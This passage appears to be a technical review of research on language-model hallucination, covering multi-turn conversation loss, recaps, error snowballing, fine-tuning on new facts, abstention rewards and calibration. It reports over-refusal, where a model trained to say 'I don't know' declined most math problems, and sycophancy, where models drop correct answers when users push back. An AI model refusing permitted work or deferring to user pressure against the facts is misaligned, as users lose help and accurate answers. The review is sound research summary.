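Zheng and colleagues gave both groups the same number of planted mistakes, so their study doesn't show whether clarifying questions prevent mistakes, but it does show how many they would have to prevent. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers are faulty and users accept 39% of those, so that 7.8% of all answers are faulty and accepted. If asking questions cut the faulty answers to 15% but users accepted 52% of them, the share would still be 7.8%. At these acceptance rates, clarifying questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the faulty answers before users accept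 fewer of them overall.

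## Designing the conversation to prevent errors

Clarifying questions take up the user's time, and models also make errors after the user has supplied every detail. A designer can prevent some of these errors by changing what is in the prompt: the instructions, the order of the information, the details the program repeats, and the model's own earlier replies. In this section, a hallucination is a fact or requirement that the model invented or assumed without support and then treats as settled. Most of the experiments instead count failed tasks, including those that failed because of ordinary mistakes.

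### How an early assumption persists

The prompt normally includes the model's earlier replies, so a guess in one of them becomes part of the text that the model continues, alongside what the user said.

A word problem used in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister and needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The table follows an invented conversation in which the user gives these details one at a time. In the first design, the model sees its earlier replies. In the second, the program starts a new conversation after every message and sends the model only a recap of what the user has said so far.

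| The user adds | The model sees its earlier replies | The model sees only a recap |
|---|---|---|
| The question: how long until Jay is ready? | Says it depends on how many snowballs he needs | Says the same |
| The fight is with his sister | **The error enters:** assumes that she is making snowballs too | Makes the same assumption |
| Jay makes 20 an hour | Calculates 40 an hour for the two of them | **The recap removes the error:** the prompt has 20 an hour for Jay and no mention of help |
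| He needs 60 | Answers an hour and a half | Answers three hours |
| Two melt every 15 minutes | Subtracts 8 from 40 and answers just under two hours | Subtracts 8 from 20 and answers five hours |

In the first design, none of the user's later messages contradicts the assumption, so nothing prompts the model to drop it. The model in the second design could guess wrong again, but it would have to make the same mistake separately each time.

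Conversations with real models fit this account. Laban and colleagues grouped conversations about code and math by how early the model first offered a full answer. Scores averaged 31 out of 100 when it did so in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they waited, though the problems that lead a model to answer early may differ in other ways. Final answers were also 20% to 300% longer than when the same request came in a single message. Even correct programs were 27% longer, which would be expected if models add code for each new detail without removing what they wrote for an earlier guess.

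### What it costs to give details one at a time

To measure the damage, Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into small pieces called shards. The first shard gave the general aim, and each of the others added one detail. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving math problems, describing tables and summarizing documents.

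Scores fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages rather than all at once. Rewording the instructions explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. Scores fell even though models could try several answers during the conversation but only one when given the full instruction.

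Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format, which allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of decline:

- **Aptitude** is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, or roughly how well the model does on a good attempt. It fell by 16%.
- **Unreliability** is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. It rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able. That conclusion depends partly on how they measure the two. On a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that drops from ten successes in ten attempts to six keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability goes from 0 to 100. Aptitude falls only when the model fails nearly every time. Even so, the result shows that many failures are avoidable, since the same model often succeeds on another attempt. Minimizing the randomness in how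 both the model and the simulated user pick tokens still left GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with an unreliability of about 30 points.

Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem in these two models. They did not have this problem when translating text that grew by two sentences with each message, because a new sentence hardly affects the translation of the earlier ones. The risk is greatest when a late detail changes the whole answer, as the melting snowballs do.

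The simulated user never corrects the model, as a real one might by saying "No, his sister isn't helping", so the experiment may overstate the loss for attentive users. But the simulated user always supplies every detail eventually, which a real user may not do, and Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse.

### Newer models

The same problem appears in models released since. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the unified definition) tested GPT-5.2 on four of the six tasks. Its average score fell from about 91% to 48.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. The original study revealed the details in a varying order. Liu and colleagues used a logical order, but GPT-4o-mini still scored only 54%, compared with 50% in the original, so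 a jumbled order is not the main cause.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all six tasks on five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. The newer models GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost 13.7 and 16.4 points, somewhat less than the 19.3 lost by the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna.

Retrieval does not remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 multi-step questions across several messages and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the program searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with the latest message alone. Using all the user's messages was better for six of the seven methods.

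Part of this loss occurs in the search. A keyword search found 45.6% of the needed passages with the original question but only 18.6% when the question was rewritten as a list of conversational clues. The rest occurs after the search, since even conversations that retrieved every needed passage scored 11.6 points lower than full questions asked at once. A developer who sees the right documents in the search log therefore can't assume that the model combined them correctly.

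Real users also change their minds, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests revised requests as well as added details. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% compared with giving the same problem in a single message. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models modified programs over eight turns. In between 40% and 73% of tasks, the program lost some behavior that had worked before, and later turns rarely restored it. A developer can catch these losses by rerunning the old tests after every change, without relying on the model to detect its own mistakes.

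### How much the model's own replies contribute

To test whether earlier guesses cause the errors, Li and colleagues replaced all the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, which made up only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instruction.

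The average effect was small, but individual effects were large in both directions. Scores rose by 22 points for calling software functions but fell by 13 for writing code, probably because the earlier replies contained the program the user was building on. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points across all tasks. Repeating "Acknowledged" to match the original length worked equally well in a subset of 264 conversations, so shorter prompts don't explain the gains.

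For the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the changes were as follows:

| Original result | Conversations | Changed after removing the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 became right (50.9%) |
| Right | 1,329 | 195 became wrong (14.7%) |

Simply repeating the last reply would have produced some of these changes. But chance alone would, on average, turn as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, so the net gain of 108 right answers is better evidence than the 303 rescues. The success rate rose from 69% to 75%.

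Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model was right to begin with. For a starting accuracy of a:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × share of errors fixed − a × share of right answers spoiled

At the rates in the table, removing every reply raises accuracy only if fewer than about 78% of answers were right at the start. If 90% were right, accuracy would fall by about 8 points.

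A program that removed only harmful replies would avoid this, but those replies are hard to identify. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though some of that is luck because each conversation had about six chances to improve. A reply's recency was almost no help in predicting whether removing it would improve the result, so deleting the last few replies is not a reliable shortcut.

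### Recaps and restarts

Another option is to repeat the details the user has given. Laban and colleagues tried recapping them at the end of the conversation and repeating all the earlier ones with every message. Liu and colleagues had a second model, the mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which the main model answered without seeing the conversation. They compared this with a plain summary and with Mem0, a tool that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later.

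Both groups tested GPT-4o-mini on code, databases, software functions and math. The last column shows the share of the loss each method recovered, measured against its own study's baseline.

| What the model receives | Study | Average score | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | Both | 87% | – |
| One detail at a time | Laban and colleagues | 50% | – |
| One detail at a time | Liu and colleagues | 54% | – |
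| All earlier details repeated with each message | Laban and colleagues | 62% | 31% |
| Recap at the end | Laban and colleagues | 67% | 44% |
| All details as a list in a new conversation | Laban and colleagues | 84% | 93% |
| Plain summary | Liu and colleagues | 55% | 3% |
| Facts from Mem0 | Liu and colleagues | 57% | 9% |
| Request rewritten by the mediator | Liu and colleagues | 74% | 61% |

A recap at the end of a conversation scores 18 points lower than a list in a new conversation, although the two contain nearly the same information. The main difference is the failed conversation before the recap, which suggests that the earlier messages still lower the score after the user has restated everything. Removing the model's replies produced only a small gain, perhaps because that experiment left the user's details scattered over several messages. Starting a new conversation with a list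 both collects the details and discards the old replies, and a designer probably needs to do both.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes badly, by asking the model to consolidate everything they have said and pasting the result into a new conversation. The 93% in the table doesn't test this advice, because the researchers supplied the list and knew it was complete. A model that writes its own recap may copy its assumptions into it, and the poor result for plain summaries is a reason for caution. Under one set of rules that Liu and colleagues obtained, the mediator avoids this problem by taking numbers and relationships only from the user's messages. In Jay's case, such a recap would include 20 an hour and leave out 40.

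The mediator may not work as well with real users. It learned its rules from the same benchmark, using examples that paired failed conversations with the complete instructions, and one simulated user's habits are easier to learn than those of many customers.

Liu and colleagues' explanation for its success is also doubtful. They argue that models fail because the user's intent is missing from the conversation, so even a larger model can't recover it. But the simulated user has normally supplied every detail by the last message, and a plain list of those details nearly restores the original score, so the model is failing to use information it already has. They also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models, but 60% is roughly the share of performance that the models kept.

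When a system uses retrieval, a recap changes the search as well as the answer. Handa and Azad found that repeating the user's details could recover the entire loss for search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, but recovered only part of it for the other methods.

A recap must also be updated when facts change. If Jay's target falls from 60 snowballs to 40, the program should replace the old number, because a recap with both doesn't show which one applies. A program can also supply an important document again just before the model has to use it. In the summarization task, 20% of the citations in final summaries referred to documents from the last of eight messages, compared with only 8% each for the second and third messages.

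### Errors that lead to further errors

The same process can occur within a single reply, because the model bases each word partly on the words it has already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false explanation. For example, if a model answers that 97 is not prime, it has to produce factors to justify this. It might write that 97 is 7 × 13, although it would correctly give 91 if asked for 7 × 13 separately. When questioned separately about their own mistakes, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%.

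These models are old, but the finding is useful because it shows that a model can give a false explanation even when it has the relevant fact. It also suggests asking for the reasoning before the answer, so that the model isn't justifying an answer it has already given.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looks for the same effect in long answers by comparing neighboring claims:

relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this one unsupported) ÷ P(next claim unsupported | this one supported)

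Errors cluster when a claim is more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two rates would be 1 if errors didn't cluster. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it rose with size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some of this reflects topics that a model knows nothing about, where every claim tends to be wrong. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. At 1.71, if 10% of claims that follow a supported claim are unsupported, about 17% of claims that follow an unsupported one are too.

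The measure can't fully separate errors that cause others from errors that share a cause, since neighboring claims often concern the same obscure detail. The ratio can also rise because a larger model is wrong less often after a supported claim, so a higher ratio doesn't mean that larger models make more errors.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) examines how errors spread from one reply to the next in three-question conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. In law, research and medicine, models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counted as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. Hallucination rates in these three subjects rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared later.

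The repeated references are clear evidence that errors carry over from one turn to the next. The overall rise in hallucinations is weaker evidence, because a language model wrote the follow-up questions and may have made them harder as the conversation went on. In the programming conversations, hallucinations became less common in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which narrowed from building a whole program to fixing a single function.

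Web search reduced errors but left many. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 60% to 30%. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, search cut wrong references on research questions from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still failed to support 52% of the claims. A program that checks only whether a cited paper exists would miss most of these errors. If the program removes or corrects a bad citation before the next message, though, the model won't copy that citation from its earlier reply.

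### Wording the instructions

The experiments described earlier suggest that telling a model what to do when it lacks information, such as abstaining or staying within its reference material, is more dependable than only asking it to be accurate. The comparison is loose because the results come from separate experiments with different models.

*HalluHard* shows the limits of asking for sources. Every question outside programming came with an instruction to cite them, yet without search, most models invented or misreported much of what they cited. The instruction made these errors easier to find, but Fan and colleagues did not run the same questions without it, so its effect on the error rate is unknown.

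The evidence on brevity is indirect. In the split conversations about code, models scored 55% when their replies were shortest and 43% when they were longer. In math, they scored about the same with the shortest replies as with medium-length ones. Fan and colleagues also found that models abstained much more on short factual questions than when writing long answers. These results don't show whether telling a model to be brief would help, because harder problems may lead to longer replies.

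A strict limit on the answer could also cause errors. Suppose a user asks in which year Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* film, and the instructions allow only a year. The model has no room to say that she didn't. It would be safer to ask for short answers but tell the model to point out mistakes in the question, even if this takes an extra sentence.

### False premises and pressure from the user

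A false statement from the user can affect the model much as its own earlier error does. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with a false continuation. A user who insists on a mistake adds more text that favors it, even without new evidence.

Models can sometimes recognize that a question is about something that does not exist. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and research papers as well as real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. This is only partly reassuring, because many false premises concern well-known things. The question about Johansson combines a famous actor with a famous film, and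 the training text includes a great deal about both.

*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests in English, French and Spanish, checks whether models reinforce a user's misconceptions, among other failures. To measure the effect of user pressure in a product, a developer can test three versions of the same question: one neutral, one that states the user's mistaken view tentatively, and one that states the same view as certain. If the answer changes between the last two, the model is responding to the user's confidence, since the facts are identical.

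The developer should also test how the model responds when users wrongly challenge a correct answer. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Are You Sure?* (2023), in which language models performed worse after being challenged. The question "Are you sure?" gives no information about what might be wrong, so a model that changes its answer in response may be deferring to the user rather than correcting an error.

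The formula for removing earlier replies also applies to follow-up checks, and it shows that a check that helps on hard questions can reduce accuracy on easy ones. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right, and a check fixes 67% of the wrong ones, the share that ChatGPT recognized in the snowballing experiment. Those fixes add 6.7 percentage points, but accuracy falls overall if the check also overturns more than about 7% of the right answers. If only 60% of the answers were right at the start, the check could overturn about 45% of them and still break even.

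A better check is for the program to start a new conversation and ask the model whether the claim is true, leaving out the original answer's reasoning, which the model might defend, and the user's doubts, which might hint at the verdict. If the two answers conflict, looking the claim up is safer than automatically accepting the second, because either could be wrong.

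## Retraining the model

Recaps, instructions and clarifying questions help only in the conversations where someone uses them. Retraining affects every conversation, for better or worse. Developers retrain a model to make more of its answers correct and to make it abstain when it lacks the answer. A method that helps with one of these goals can hinder the other. In this section, a hallucination is a wrong factual answer that the model gives when it could have abstained.

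### Teaching a model new facts

The obvious remedy for a missing fact is to train the model on it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, examined what this does to the facts a model already has. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out what the model knew, they had it answer each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the questions into four groups:

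- **Highly known:** the answer is always right when the model picks the most likely tokens.
- **Maybe known:** it is sometimes right when the model picks the most likely tokens.
- **Weakly known:** it is right only in some of the attempts where the model draws tokens at random.
- **Unknown:** it is never right.

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, and tested it on questions that were not in the training sets. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and test accuracy had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

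test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves about 36.4%. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell by the same 4.2 percentage points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. These models always answered, so the share of wrong answers rose from 57.0% to 61.2%.

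Training only on unknown facts did far more damage. Accuracy on highly known test questions, which the model had reliably answered before, fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early or removing examples that contain facts the model doesn't know. Both methods protect what the model already knows, but neither helps a developer who wants to add new facts. They are better suited to fine-tuning that teaches a style or a task, where new facts are incidental. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 applied this lesson by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

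Fine-tuning can still make more answers correct by improving how the model uses half-known facts. Training on the "maybe known" group gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training on the "highly known" group. Most of the gain came from other "maybe known" questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%.

### Why the old facts suffer

Researchers have proposed three explanations for the damage. Training on unknown facts may teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, new facts may use up limited storage, or they may interfere with similar facts the model already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared these explanations using invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such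 as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They trained models to assign each invented place to a real country, then tested them on real places whose countries the models had known before this training.

Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on the real places by 39 percentage points from its peak. When the places had random labels instead, accuracy never dropped by more than 4 points, even with a million facts. The models learned all the new facts in both cases, so limited storage can't explain the difference. Names that mixed realistic and random pieces caused drops in between. With 10,000 new facts, the drop grew steadily as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for random labels to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

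Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory in which each subject has an internal representation. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes similar subjects, such as Milan, toward "Greece":

push on an old fact = learning rate × effect on the competing answers × overlap between the two subjects

This fits earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

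The full theory predicts that forgetting of an old fact rises with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. The theory predicts the correct order for the four kinds of name. However, the measured similarity to real cities was 0.45 for random labels and 0.71 for realistic names. If these values are used as the overlap, a million random labels should cause much more forgetting than 10,000 realistic names, but they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues call the theory qualitative, and the similarity they measured is evidently not quite the overlap in the theory.

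The experiment also leaves part of the first explanation untested. It counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Fine-tuning could also teach a model to guess at questions it never answered correctly, and this measure would not count those guesses.

### Adding facts with less damage

The same study tested two ways to protect the old facts. One is to update only the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different places in the text, and leave the rest fixed. The other is self-distillation. The developer first trains the model briefly on known facts so that it learns the answer format, and saves a frozen copy. Training then continues on the full data with a penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities:

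training loss = error on the training text + λ × difference from the frozen copy's probabilities

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues report the same pattern for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
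|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without new facts | – | 96% |

Self-distillation is the only one of these methods that adds new facts and keeps most of the old ones. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well, with accuracy on the old facts between 78% and 84%. How the model's outputs change seems to matter, rather than how far its parameters move.

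The damage was smaller with more typical training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points below where the model had started and 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of the runs. After self-distillation, accuracy was 3.1 points above the starting level, and the model followed instructions slightly better than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes on general instructions should therefore expect a modest loss, not the roughly 15 points lost in the controlled experiment.

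None of these tests included abstention, so every answer that was not right was wrong.

### Preference training for factual answers

The same problem is less obvious in long answers, because a reply can be accurate and still contain facts that are new to the model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FLAME* using biographies, which they scored with FActScore. This metric splits a text into small factual claims and measures the share that are correct.

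In a pilot study, giving Llama 2 7B a search tool raised the score of the biographies it wrote from 39.1% to 55.4%. When the same model was then trained on these biographies to write without the tool, it scored 35.7%, slightly lower than the 37.9% it reached when trained on biographies it had written from memory.

The contrast was much larger after preference training with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. When the preferred biography came from the model with search and the rejected one from the model without it, the score fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false claims per biography. When both came from the model without search and the preferred one had the higher FActScore, the score rose to 41.6%, with 20.7 false claims per biography. The first kind of pair apparently trained the model to write in detail about people it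 had little information about.

FLAME applies this lesson to general instructions in three steps:

1. The model judges whether an instruction needs a factual answer.
2. For factual instructions, supervised fine-tuning uses answers from the pretrained model instead of human ones. For the rest, it uses the human answers.
3. Preference training combines the usual pairs, chosen for helpfulness, with pairs in which a retrieval-based checker found one reply more accurate than the other.

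The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B. The last column shows how often an automatic judge preferred the model to the one trained in the standard way.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – |
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
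| The same, plus standard preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| The same, plus preference training for accuracy alone | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

FLAME reduced false claims by about a fifth compared with standard training, without making the model less helpful. But the FLAME-trained model's biographies still contained more false claims than true ones, and twice as many false claims as the pretrained model's. Part of the increase comes from length, since training for helpfulness favors longer replies. Lin and colleagues did not measure abstention, though they give an example in which the FLAME-trained model wrote less about an obscure actress and so made fewer errors.

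Later work has found that preference training on a fixed set of pairs is a weak way to reduce errors. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. After this training, the model answered 41% of questions correctly across four question sets, answered 51% wrongly and abstained on 8%. Collecting new pairs from the updated model and training again reduced wrong answers to 32% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised them to 43%. Reinforcement learning that scored the model's newest answers throughout training cut wrong answers to 19%, with 44% correct and 37% abstentions.

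### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a model can't answer a question correctly, the developer can still train it to abstain. The simplest way is to replace the answers to unknown questions in the training data with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-known, half-unknown mixture. The percentages below are shares of all test questions, calculated from their published figures.

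| Training data | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers throughout, trained to the end | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown questions, stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for unknown questions, trained to the end | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the new labels prevented about five wrong answers for every right one. They also prevented most of the damage from long training, presumably because the model no longer had to learn thousands of unfamiliar facts.

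*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already developed this idea into a training method. The model first answers every training question once. The researchers then add a statement after the correct answer in the training data, "I am sure" if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce both the answer and the statement of certainty.

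This version keeps the true answer even when the model got it wrong, so the model still trains on new facts. The harm is probably small, since Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data and Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage comes later in training. One attempt per question is also a crude test of knowledge. In a variant, the model answered each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers were labelled "I am unsure". This variant generally did better, although it labels half the questions uncertain however much the model knows.

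Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their main score, average precision, is high when a model's most confident answers are correct. In tests with a single training task, R-Tuning scored higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. On one question set, it led by less than half a point at every model size when the subjects were those used in training. On new subjects from that set, its results ranged from 13 points ahead for the largest model to 3 points behind for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average precision does not measure how many questions a model declines, so a model can score high while refusing far too often.

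### A reward with three levels

Supervised training fixes in advance which questions the model should answer with "I don't know", although what the model can answer changes as it learns. Reinforcement learning can instead score each answer the model produces during training. Rewarding accuracy alone encourages guessing (see the section on scoring), so Wei and colleagues gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

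Their algorithm has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group of four contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers.

| | Reward of 1 or 0 | Advantage | Three-level reward | Advantage |
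|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | | −0.25 | |

With two levels, training discourages the abstention exactly as much as the wrong answers. With three, the abstention is above the average of −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question. (Wei and colleagues' own two-level reward is 1 or −1, which leads to the same advantages.)

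If the group instead had two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average would be 0.25 and training would discourage abstaining. Training encourages abstaining only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the model should learn to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Changing the reward for abstaining to r moves that threshold to a probability of (1 + r)/2. With a reward of 0.5, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

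### What the three-level reward achieved

Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of general questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the models' average results across the four sets when they had to answer from memory. Abstentions are calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
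|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32% / 53% / 15% | 23% / 61% / 16% |
| Supervised, true answers only | 25% / 75% / 0% | 21% / 79% / 0% |
| Supervised, "I don't know" for unknown questions | 20% / 34% / 47% | 10% / 11% / 79% |
| Reinforcement learning, two levels | 37% / 63% / 0% | 29% / 71% / 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, three levels | 31% / 21% / 49% | 19% / 13% / 69% |

The three-level reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by about 33 per 100 questions and its right answers by one. The two-level reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 6 more right answers per 100 questions than the three-level reward, but it also gave about 43 more wrong ones.

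The supervised method, which Wei and colleagues adapted from R-Tuning, shows why a lower error rate can be misleading. It reduced Llama's wrong answers by 37%, but also its right answers by 38%. Selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, stayed at about 63%, so discarding the original model's answers at random would have worked as well. The method did identify some errors, since its selective risk was lower than that of training on true answers only, but this only made up for the accuracy lost through supervised training.

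When Llama also received retrieved documents, the three-level reward raised its right answers from 38% to 44%, cut wrong ones from 54% to 19%, and raised abstentions from 8% to 37%. Llama answered 52% of questions correctly with the two-level reward, so the three-level version probably abstained on some questions it could have learned to answer.

The benefit was smaller for larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG with documents, wrong answers fell from 44% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B, but from 27% to 18% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wei and colleagues also compared a trained Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-5 and describe it as competitive. Averaged over the four question sets, the published scores work out as follows:

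| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 51% | 29% | 21% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B after training | 51% | 21% | 28% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 28% | 7% | 30% |

Training helped the Llama model without reducing its correct answers. The trained model has a lower error rate than GPT-5 almost entirely because it answers fewer questions. When they do answer, the two models are about equally reliable.

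### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also report how likely its answer is to be right and leave the user to decide whether to rely on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

| | Stated confidence of 90% | Stated confidence of 10% |
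|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.01 |

The squared term, called the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. One might worry that a model could earn it cheaply by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and admitting as much. The first term prevents this. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

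This reaches its maximum, p², when q equals p. A model that reports its confidence honestly therefore scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every confidence score has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence would score 0, so training would favor the absurd answer.

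Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs of text. Some questions were missing paragraphs needed to answer them. They also tested the model on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
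|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The training made the model's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no drawbacks. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

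The model never abstains, however, so 37.9% of its HotpotQA answers were still wrong, slightly more than the 37.0% with the ordinary reward. To reduce false answers, a developer would have to withhold those with low confidence, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that this works well. A model that attached "62%" to every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the developer choose which answers to withhold. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so withholding low-confidence answers would help, but many errors would still get through.

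### Refusing too much and losing other skills

A model that learns to say "I don't know" to factual questions may start saying it to other kinds of questions too. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on general knowledge, then tested them on grade-school math problems. Before this training, the model solved 83% of the problems. After the supervised method based on R-Tuning, it solved 2% and abstained on 91%. After training with the three-level reward, it solved 85%, got 13% wrong and abstained on 3%.

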